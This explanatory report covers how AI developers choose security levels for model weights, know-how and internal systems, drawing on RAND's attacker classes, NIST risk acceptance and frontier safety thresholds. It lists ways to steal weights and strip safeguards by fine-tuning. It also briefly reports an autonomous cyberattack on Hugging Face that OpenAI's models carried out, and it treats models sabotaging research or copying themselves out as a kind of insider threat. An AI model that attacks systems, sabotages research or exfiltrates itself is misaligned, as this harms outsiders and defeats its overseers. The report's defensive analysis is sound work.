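# How AI developers decide how much to protect model weights and internal systems, and which security risks to accept

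## What are AI developers protecting, and what does it mean to accept a security risk?

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spend heavily to train large models, which they run for customers over the internet. An intruder might want the finished model, the know-how and data behind it, or control of the computers on which staff build and run it. Possible intruders range from amateur hackers to the intelligence services of large states, and no company can keep all of them out. Each developer therefore decides which intruders to defend against, and some risk remains. In security management, risk acceptance means that someone with the authority to decide chooses to tolerate a risk rather than reduce it further.

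*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, found that some AI developers had committed to securing their models against criminal syndicates and insiders (people who misuse legitimate access), while others had made no public security commitment. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (2026) repeated a Financial Times story in which two unnamed people placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five recognised protection levels. Reuters could not verify the story.

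### Model weights

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers to predict the next piece of text. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computers to run it can use the model.

The file is large, though not unwieldy. Take a model with one trillion parameters, and suppose that each takes up two bytes:

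1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about 2 terabytes.

The weights would fit on one portable drive, and copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists the size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) as an advantage for defenders, because theft of so much data is easier to notice or prevent.

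Creating a model's weights costs far more than copying them. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

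### Know-how, code, data and internal systems

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. As a measure of their value, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. While weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some are compact enough to be leaked in a conversation at a party.

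A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but they provide only one model. Using a stolen training method requires computers, data and engineers, but the method can then improve every model the thief builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who obtained it before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in building models, but no usable model.

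Training code and data are closely related to the insights, since the code often contains them. Developers have less exclusive control over data because they collect much of it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers.

Internal systems are the computing clusters, code repositories, staff accounts, tools and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that a developer uses. An intruder may value them mainly as a way into everything else. They can also do damage outside the company without any intruder. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

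Theft is only one kind of loss. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties cybersecurity risk to the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that someone reads what they should not, alters it, or stops others from using it. RAND concentrated on theft and left tampering and loss of service outside its scope. The trade publication SecurityWeek warned that "poisoned" weights could make a model's output wrong or even dangerous. Most of the other entries below on tampering and lost service are inferences from NIST's general definition.

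| Asset | Theft | Tampering | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The thief can run and alter the model at once | The model gives wrong or dangerous output | Customers have no model until the developer restores a copy |
| Algorithmic insights | A well-equipped rival builds better models of its own | Researchers build on false results | Staff must rediscover what they lost |
| Training code and data | The thief saves years of engineering and learns the methods in the code | A planted flaw passes into later models | Training stops |
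| Internal systems | Stolen accounts and keys open the way to the other assets | The intruder grants new access or disables monitoring | Research and customer services may halt together |

### Why a stolen copy is an unusual loss

A developer can't disable stolen weights the way a company can change a stolen password. A copied file runs on any suitable computer for as long as someone keeps it, and the thief can pass it on. The developer may not even notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented case of deliberate weight theft was known as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because an intelligence service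 that had copied a model would have every reason to keep quiet.

Someone who steals the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for a stolen copy running elsewhere. Developers also train their models to decline dangerous requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights, but further training can undo them. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described numerous such models that people had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight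 model must include malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it remains unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

The same reasoning applies to weights stolen from closed models, which are on average more capable than open ones. A thief would also lack the legal, commercial and reputational reasons a known company has to be cautious. Some evidence suggests that leaving harmful topics out of the training data makes misuse harder even for someone who has the weights, though *International AI Safety Report 2025* still judged such techniques immature.

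Stolen model weights become less valuable as open-weight models catch up. According to the Singapore Consensus, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. After that, a stolen copy offers little that anyone couldn't download for free, but the thief could still do harm in the meantime.

Much of that harm would fall on outsiders. The developer would lose revenue and some of its lead, but a cyberattack planned with the stolen model would also harm people who had no part in deciding how well to guard it. In the press release for its study, RAND (2024) quoted co-author Sella Nevo as saying that AI security had until recently been "primarily a commercial concern". NIST's definition of cybersecurity risk is already wider and includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. But the developer still decides how much risk to its weights to accept, even though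 that risk falls partly on other people's safety.

### The vocabulary of risk

The terms for such decisions come from ordinary corporate security. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, which are measures that make an attack less likely, easier to detect or less harmful. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are working. In an invented example, a developer estimates a 20 per cent chance each year that someone will use a stolen password to copy its weights if it does nothing, and a 2 per cent chance with its controls in place. These figures are the likelihoods used to assess the inherent and residual risk. Risk managers combine likelihood with impact, and the controls may not reduce the impact of a successful theft.

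Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation says it is willing to carry. Statements of risk appetite tend to be broad, so managers turn them into measurable limits, which NIST calls risk tolerance. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a chief executive who has no appetite for risk from software flaws that already have a patch. Senior managers translate this into deadlines of 14 days for critical patches and 120 days for the rest, so the company still carries the risk until it applies each patch.

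Each risk also needs a risk owner, a named person accountable for it and for the company's response. Someone else may run the controls day to day. The owner compares the residual risk with the limit and, if the risk exceeds it, looks for a further response.

### Four responses to a stolen password

NIST's guides list four responses to a risk: reduce ("mitigate") it, avoid it, transfer it or accept it. One attack shows how they differ. An attacker lures a researcher to a fake login page, collects the password, signs in to the company network and copies a file of weights to an outside server.

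The developer adds controls to reduce the risk. Quinn and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a company with sensitive financial data has weak and reused passwords, and most of their measures apply here too. Multi-factor login requires a physical token as well as the password, so the password alone no longer opens the account. Warning banners and the threat of prosecution may deter some people. Monitoring software alerts the security team when an account connects to data it doesn't need. Encryption makes a copied file useless to a thief who lacks the key. RAND also recommends the simpler step of giving fewer people access to the weights, which reduces the number of passwords worth stealing.

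Controls that act after a file is stolen help less than usual, because the security team can reset the password and shut the intruder out but cannot get the file back. Most of the effort therefore has to go into stopping the intruder before the copy is complete. Controls also have drawbacks and create risks of their own. Quinn and colleagues note that multi-factor login can lower productivity when users struggle with it.

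Avoiding the risk means giving up the activity that creates it. Quinn and colleagues describe a manufacturer that keeps its industrial control systems off every other network because its chief executive will not tolerate any chance of a corrupted product. A developer could likewise block ordinary staff accounts from all access to the weights, so that a stolen password would not expose them. RAND's study suggests that this is less drastic than it sounds, since most work with a model does not require unrestricted read access to the full weights. Complete isolation is harder, because customers expect the model to be online and the computers that serve them need some outside connection. The surest way to avoid the risk would be not to train or keep the model at all, but the developer would then lose everything it hoped to gain from it.

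Transfer shifts part of a risk's consequences to another party, most often an insurer. A policy might pay for the investigation and some of the lost revenue. NIST cautions that customers' trust cannot be transferred this way, and insurance leaves even more of the harm uncovered when weights are stolen. The payout goes to the developer and neither retrieves the copy nor protects the people someone might use it against, so most of the potential harm to the public remains.

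In practice, a developer combines these responses, but some risk remains. An attacker might take over a session after the researcher has logged in with both password and token, or bribe the researcher. The owner can accept the remaining risk if they judge it to be within the company's limits, even if it isn't trivial. The company then adds no further controls but keeps monitoring the risk, because it may become more likely or a cheaper remedy may appear.

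### Acceptance by decision and by default

When an organization deliberately accepts a risk, it records the decision. In one of NIST's examples, a company keeps a computer in a reception area that is often unattended. The estimated chance of theft is 75 per cent and the loss would be $2,000, for an exposure of $1,500. The computer's owner confirms that it holds no confidential data and accepts the risk, and the risk record cites a dated decision memo. Anyone who later puts sensitive files on the computer can see from the record which assumption no longer holds.

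A company can also accept a risk without anyone deciding to. Suppose that the developer with the password problem plans to give physical tokens to all staff but runs short of money before it reaches the contractors, and the task stays on a list for a year. Contractors' passwords still open the network, so the company carries the same risk as if an executive had approved it. But nobody has compared the risk with the company's risk appetite, taken responsibility for the result, or set a date to review it. Quinn and colleagues call this implicit acceptance. They do not allow "ignore" as a fifth response to risk, because ignoring a risk means passively accepting it. They write that many incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that managers below them were accepting serious risks.

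A company cannot validly accept a risk that the law requires it to address, even if a manager signs off on it. The NIST guide describes a manager who decides that customers' pharmaceutical records on an unencrypted laptop pose an acceptably low risk, although the law requires the company to protect those records.

Plans for future protection fall between the two kinds. US federal agencies may record a weakness with the steps and dates for repairing it, and treat the risk as outside their limits but not accepted. Quinn and colleagues recommend that private companies be stricter and count a risk as accepted until the planned remedy is in place. By that standard, an AI developer that promises stronger protection for its weights next year has accepted the current risk until that protection is in place.

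## How are protection levels for model weights defined?

A developer that wants to stop some attackers and accept the risk from others needs a way to tell them apart and some idea of what it takes to stop each kind. In its study of model weights, RAND (2024) proposed sorting attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matching each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. SL3, for example, should stop an OC3 attacker.

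The protection levels are based on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Researchers defined classes of attacker, listed the ways to steal weights, estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method, and then chose controls for each level.

### Five classes of attacker

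RAND defined the classes by the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. The figures are upper limits.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
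| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have fewer resources but do have access |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
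| OC5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The OC classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two of them. RAND estimated that the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A company that stops at SL4 is therefore assuming that it won't be among any such state's top few targets.

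Attackers differ in money, skill, staff and prior access, and RAND combined all of these into one scale. The scale fits least well at OC3, which includes both a group of ten experienced hackers with no prior access and a disgruntled researcher who has little hacking skill but already works with the model. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, even though the controls only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark combines both sets of controls, so a company that could stop the hackers but not the researcher would fall short of SL3, and readers couldn't tell why from its security level alone.

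### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND next listed 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. A real theft would probably combine several. The researchers looked for evidence that someone had used each technique against real digital systems. If they found none, they still included the technique if most experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said they knew of attacks that had never become public.

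The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or misusing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model by collecting its answers
- tapping networks or picking up signals that leak from equipment
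- entering buildings or tampering with devices
- compromising suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

Many of the attacks on the list are mundane. Intruders got into the password manager LastPass through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers.

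RAND warned that strong security in one category does not make up for a gap in another, since each category can give attackers a separate path to the weights. For example, guards and locked doors don't stop a malicious software update.

### Scoring one attack

AI developers train and run their models on many layers of software, known together as the machine-learning stack. RAND's experts judged how likely a single operation from each class would be to find and exploit an existing flaw in one of these layers, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND published scores of 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2, 4 for both OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. In its press release, RAND said an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent.

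The experts estimated these percentages for an imagined average technology company with only SL1 protection. For attacks that bypass a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company had that defence. An attack succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when further steps remain, so the 80 per cent is not the chance of losing the model. The estimate accounts for whether the flaw exists, and whether the attacker can exploit it and would think it worth the cost and risk. For a class that includes different kinds of attacker, such as OC3, the score is for whichever member is best at that attack.

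RAND then placed each control in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on the attack that the control defends against. For example, amateurs score 1 on flaws in the machine-learning stack and OC2 attackers score 2, so defences against this attack start at SL2. The last column below applies the same rule to other scores from RAND's table.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
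|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Using flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding flaws in the machine-learning stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

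The rule treats a score of 1 as infeasible, but a chance of just under 20 per cent is not negligible when many people try. RAND pointed out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each of 20 amateurs had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent.

The true figure would probably be lower, because real attackers all probe the same software and their attempts aren't independent. Still, a company that attracts many weak attackers may need some defences earlier than the rule implies.

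Besides applying the rule, RAND's researchers considered how controls work together and how many backups a company needs in case a control fails. They revised each list over several rounds with the experts.

### What changes between SL1 and SL5

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has every control from SL1 to SL3. The handling of the weights file gives a good idea of how they differ:

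- **SL1:** The file stays inside the company, which encrypts it as best it can and logs access.
- **SL2:** The company keeps the file only on servers, never on laptops, and monitors copies across its network.
- **SL3:** Staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions may need approval from more than one person.
- **SL4:** The company isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. Where the technology is available, special processors shield the weights while the model is running.
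- **SL5:** Except for copies in production use, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even approved staff cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room.

The SL4 limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the file. If hardware capped the connection at one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte file would take

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 16,000,000 seconds, or about 185 days.

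The security team would then have about six months to notice, instead of a few hours. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

Substantial protection against a company's own people begins at SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme and reduces the number of people who can access the weights. At SL4, the company occasionally tests employees' integrity and also vets its investors. SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters the protected area.

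Higher levels also require more independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND assumed that some layers would fail because states may hold large stocks of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. From SL4 upwards, it wanted purpose-built hardware at the most critical points because it did not trust software or general-purpose hardware there.

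Much of SL1 and SL2 consists of ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor login, timely software updates and staff training. The higher levels interfere more with work. At SL4, preventing leaks takes priority over the organisation's other goals. At SL5, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in a running service.

RAND words its definition of the highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most attackers in the matching category, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

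### From levels to lists of controls

RAND's 2024 overview of SL3 added about 40 measures to those of the lower levels, but brief entries such as "insider threat program" left companies to work out much of the detail. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. They address 31 attack vectors that the researchers considered highly feasible. RAND designed the list so that a company could put the controls in place gradually, over six to twelve months, and the company would carry part of the risk until it finished.

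RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of numbered security controls that many organisations with high security needs already use. The controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, which makes it easier to turn a general protection level into specific duties. For example, one control covers pairs of interlocking doors that stop an intruder from slipping in behind an authorised employee. NIST leaves the locations blank, and a draft standard for SL5 fills them in as "All Red Zone entry and exit points", where a red zone is an area that may hold protected information.

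That draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the controls that take longest to prepare and leaves most of the others that SL5 needs to later versions. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

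The draft assumes an attack at RAND's OC5 level, with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. They expect more of a model's value to come from this internal work than from paying customers, and they think states would have strong reasons to steal such a model or to stop a rival from having one. The draft therefore covers tampering and loss of service as well as theft, and it protects research code, input data and model outputs along with the weights. It also counts a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no controls specifically for that case.

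In the proposed design, developers keep their most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated groups of computers inside a network that has no outside connections. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave. AI-generated research experiments run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Because of this limit, staff would have to move large files on encrypted physical media.

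One reason to start early is that a company that finishes a conventional data centre in 2027 can't convert it in a few months. The network's equipment must stay in rooms that follow US intelligence standards for facilities holding highly classified material. In these rooms, the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and shielding blocks radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. Builders should include as much of this shielding as they can during construction.

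Developers have to plan even further ahead for chips, because other companies design them. An AI chip for SL5 would need to store its own secret keys, deny its host computer access, and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial chipmakers do not claim to protect against physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so AI developers have to request them while the chipmaker is still planning the design.

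Nevo reached a similar conclusion about facilities in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing that no existing site could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. He proposed small pilot sites that would run models but not train them, followed by full-scale SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. He wanted the United States to develop the tools in advance so that it could use them quickly if a model became critical to national security, but he did not argue that companies should adopt SL5 immediately.

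A secure site is easier to design if it only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes such a site, with strict separation between parts of the system and links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. The site's drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software, which would make it a poor place for research.

Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they have not solved. Private companies may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect data that an adversary has designed to corrupt a model. They are also unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the most capable state attackers. If it can't, developers may have to give up training a single model across several sites, because moving the necessary data on physical media could be too slow.

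### Separate levels for know-how

Securing model weights, even perfectly, does not protect the methods used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore defined a second scale for algorithmic insights, with levels ISL1 to ISL5. They kept RAND's five attacker classes and nine attack categories but, after consulting 20 experts, revised the list of attacks to 44 vectors. Six are new, including a friendly stranger asking questions, former employees taking knowledge with them, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

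Developers apply the levels for insights in addition to those for weights, since someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. The two levels can differ. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it considers the weights a more likely target.

The main difference is that know-how can be very small. A 500-word description of a training method takes up about 3,000 bytes as plain text. The one-megabit-per-second cap that delays the theft of a two-terabyte file for 185 days would let that description through in a fortieth of a second. A researcher could also memorise it and leave the building without carrying anything.

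Know-how is also spread across people and documents, so a company can't keep it off laptops the way SL2 requires for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the difficulty of protecting an insight depends on how complex it is, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. By these criteria, some of the most valuable ideas are hard to protect, including the basic mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

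The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, which means gathering information from people, whether through bribery, blackmail, or careless talk at conferences and social events. They also judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, because these depend mainly on mistakes by the company, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may also reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't supposed to see it.

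The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it:

- **ISL2:** Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- **ISL3:** The company sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and monitors information that passes between them.
- **ISL4:** Encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee can reach only one area.
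- **ISL5:** Nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions and live on site.

This is a greater burden than protecting a file, because it limits what researchers can say to each other. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and strict compartments prevent that. Most of the experts with an intelligence background considered soundproof rooms and shielding against stray signals essential to stop state attackers, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money.

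### How reliable are the levels?

RAND's scores are expert judgements. Most of the experts consulted in 2024 commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are the researchers' interpretation of the central opinion. The experts' views were fairly close on ordinary hacking and on OC1 to OC3. They differed widely on physical access, suppliers and human spies, and on OC4 and OC5, so the estimates are weakest where a developer has to decide whether to defend against states. Most experts agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about attacks specific to AI, including those that exploit flaws in the machine-learning stack.

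Scores for similar attacks can differ greatly between studies. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs the lowest score for attacks through outside code that a company builds into its own. In the 2026 study of insights, experts rated attacks through the software supply chain as feasible even for amateurs. The two studies had different targets, experts and rating methods, so the change doesn't prove that such attacks had become easier, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't base a large decision on a single score.

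RAND partly addressed these doubts by checking opinion against evidence. It disregarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers if members of that class had already carried it out. It also expected its remaining errors to be underestimates of attackers' abilities, because states conceal their best methods and most of their intrusions go undiscovered for years. The usual practice of judging an attack by its cost can also mislead, because a state that has already paid to develop a tool can reuse it for very little.

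A deeper limitation is that the scores describe attacks on a company with only SL1 protection, so they are closer to what risk managers call inherent risk than to residual risk. They help to show which attacks a company should prepare for, but they don't measure how likely a company with all the SL3 controls still is to lose its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues went a little further by asking experts how well attacks could be countered as well as how feasible they were. They used the gap between the answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong. But the answers were still judgements, and the researchers did not test any real system.

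RAND also intended its 2024 benchmarks to inform security teams' decisions, not override them, and described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It recognized that a company can follow every instruction in a flexible framework and remain insecure, while a detailed list can draw attention away from a company's particular weaknesses. RAND leaned towards detail because companies left to themselves could reach very different ideas of what good security means, and outsiders would share the consequences. The 262 controls for SL3 are more detailed still. They make it easier to check whether a company has done what it promised, but they may also make people more likely to assume that a company is secure because it has completed the list.

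RAND defines each level separately from its list of controls. SL3 means that OC3 attackers will probably fail, and the SL3 benchmark lists the controls that the researchers estimate are the minimum needed to achieve that. A company could have every control on the list and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy, or it could stop the same attackers with a somewhat different set of controls. The experts generally agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, and others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, the top of the scale needs to be revised.

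According to RAND, a company that consistently falls short of a benchmark has reason to doubt that it can stop the matching attackers, but meeting the benchmark does not guarantee that it can. To learn more, the company has to test its defences. SL2 requires reviews by outsiders, and SL3 adds attacks by an elite external team with access to the system's design and code. At SL4, testers also try to steal the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. A failed attempt is good evidence that the defences would stop attackers with similar skills and resources, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a state with 1,000 specialists. Nevo wrote that commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced state methods. He proposed that US intelligence and military agencies test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders'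 credentials.

Even a successful test can go out of date. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with less money more capable. If a $10,000 operation can one day do what used to cost $1 million, a company that keeps the same controls will stop fewer attackers than its protection level suggests.

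## How does a developer decide which level a model needs?

Developers publish frontier safety frameworks that set out their rules for deciding how much protection a model needs. Staff test a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and compare the result with a capability threshold that the company chose earlier. If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies the security its policy requires at that level. Otherwise, the company can keep its existing protection.

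A company could skip the testing and guard every model as heavily as possible, but heavy security is expensive and slows research, and its benefit depends on what the model can do. Suppose that a set of controls cuts the yearly chance of theft by a state-sponsored group from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If a stolen copy would cause $50 million of harm, the controls prevent an expected loss of

(0.10 − 0.02) × $50 million = $4 million a year.

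If a stolen copy would cause $50 billion of harm, the same controls prevent an expected loss of $4 billion a year. Nobody can estimate the real figures reliably, so developers use a threshold as a rough substitute for the calculation. A more dangerous model also attracts stronger attackers. A state that would ignore a customer-service chatbot might spend heavily to steal a model that can design weapons.

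The thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, follow this reasoning. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, it recommends security that can stop well-resourced groups. Once models can automate AI research, it recommends security that can also stop groups backed by top-tier states.

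### Testing a model against a threshold

A test is informative only if testers draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation, because a thief would have plenty of time to do the same. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much, but any ability they did miss could have left a model with weaker security than the policy intended.

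Tests also have to leave a margin, since models keep improving between rounds. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, and new tests every three months. In one area of risk, its tests were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also switched to testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements. Staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, rather than rely on tests specified in advance.

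The margin matters especially for security because security takes time to build. RAND's SL3 controls take six to twelve months to put in place, so a company that started only after a worrying test result could spend up to a year below the level its own policy requires, or have to stop using the model.

As models approach a threshold, developers find it harder to show that they remain below it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research, but it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.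 Acting on a result like this is cautious, because the developer doesn't wait for proof of danger, but someone still has to decide how much doubt justifies acting.

### The threshold for automated research

Comparing a model with a threshold can take a lot of judgement, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

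Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute.

Two such years in succession give

9 × 9 = 81 times.

Progress would therefore have to reach about 81-fold in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the results. The comparison uses two baselines. One is a counterfactual estimate of the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

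In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving the overall rate flat. Anthropic intends the threshold as a sign of runaway self-improvement. It acknowledged that the threshold had proved difficult to put into practice.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that by METR's calculation the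 private figures implied a factor of 1.97. On the baseline in Anthropic's example, that would be growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at a factor of two. Zinner added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

On 10 November, according to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as measured acceleration. This is sensible for security, since measured trends lag behind the research that produces them and protection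 takes time to build. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expected. It had also kept METR from publishing some forecasts on the grounds that they could help other developers.

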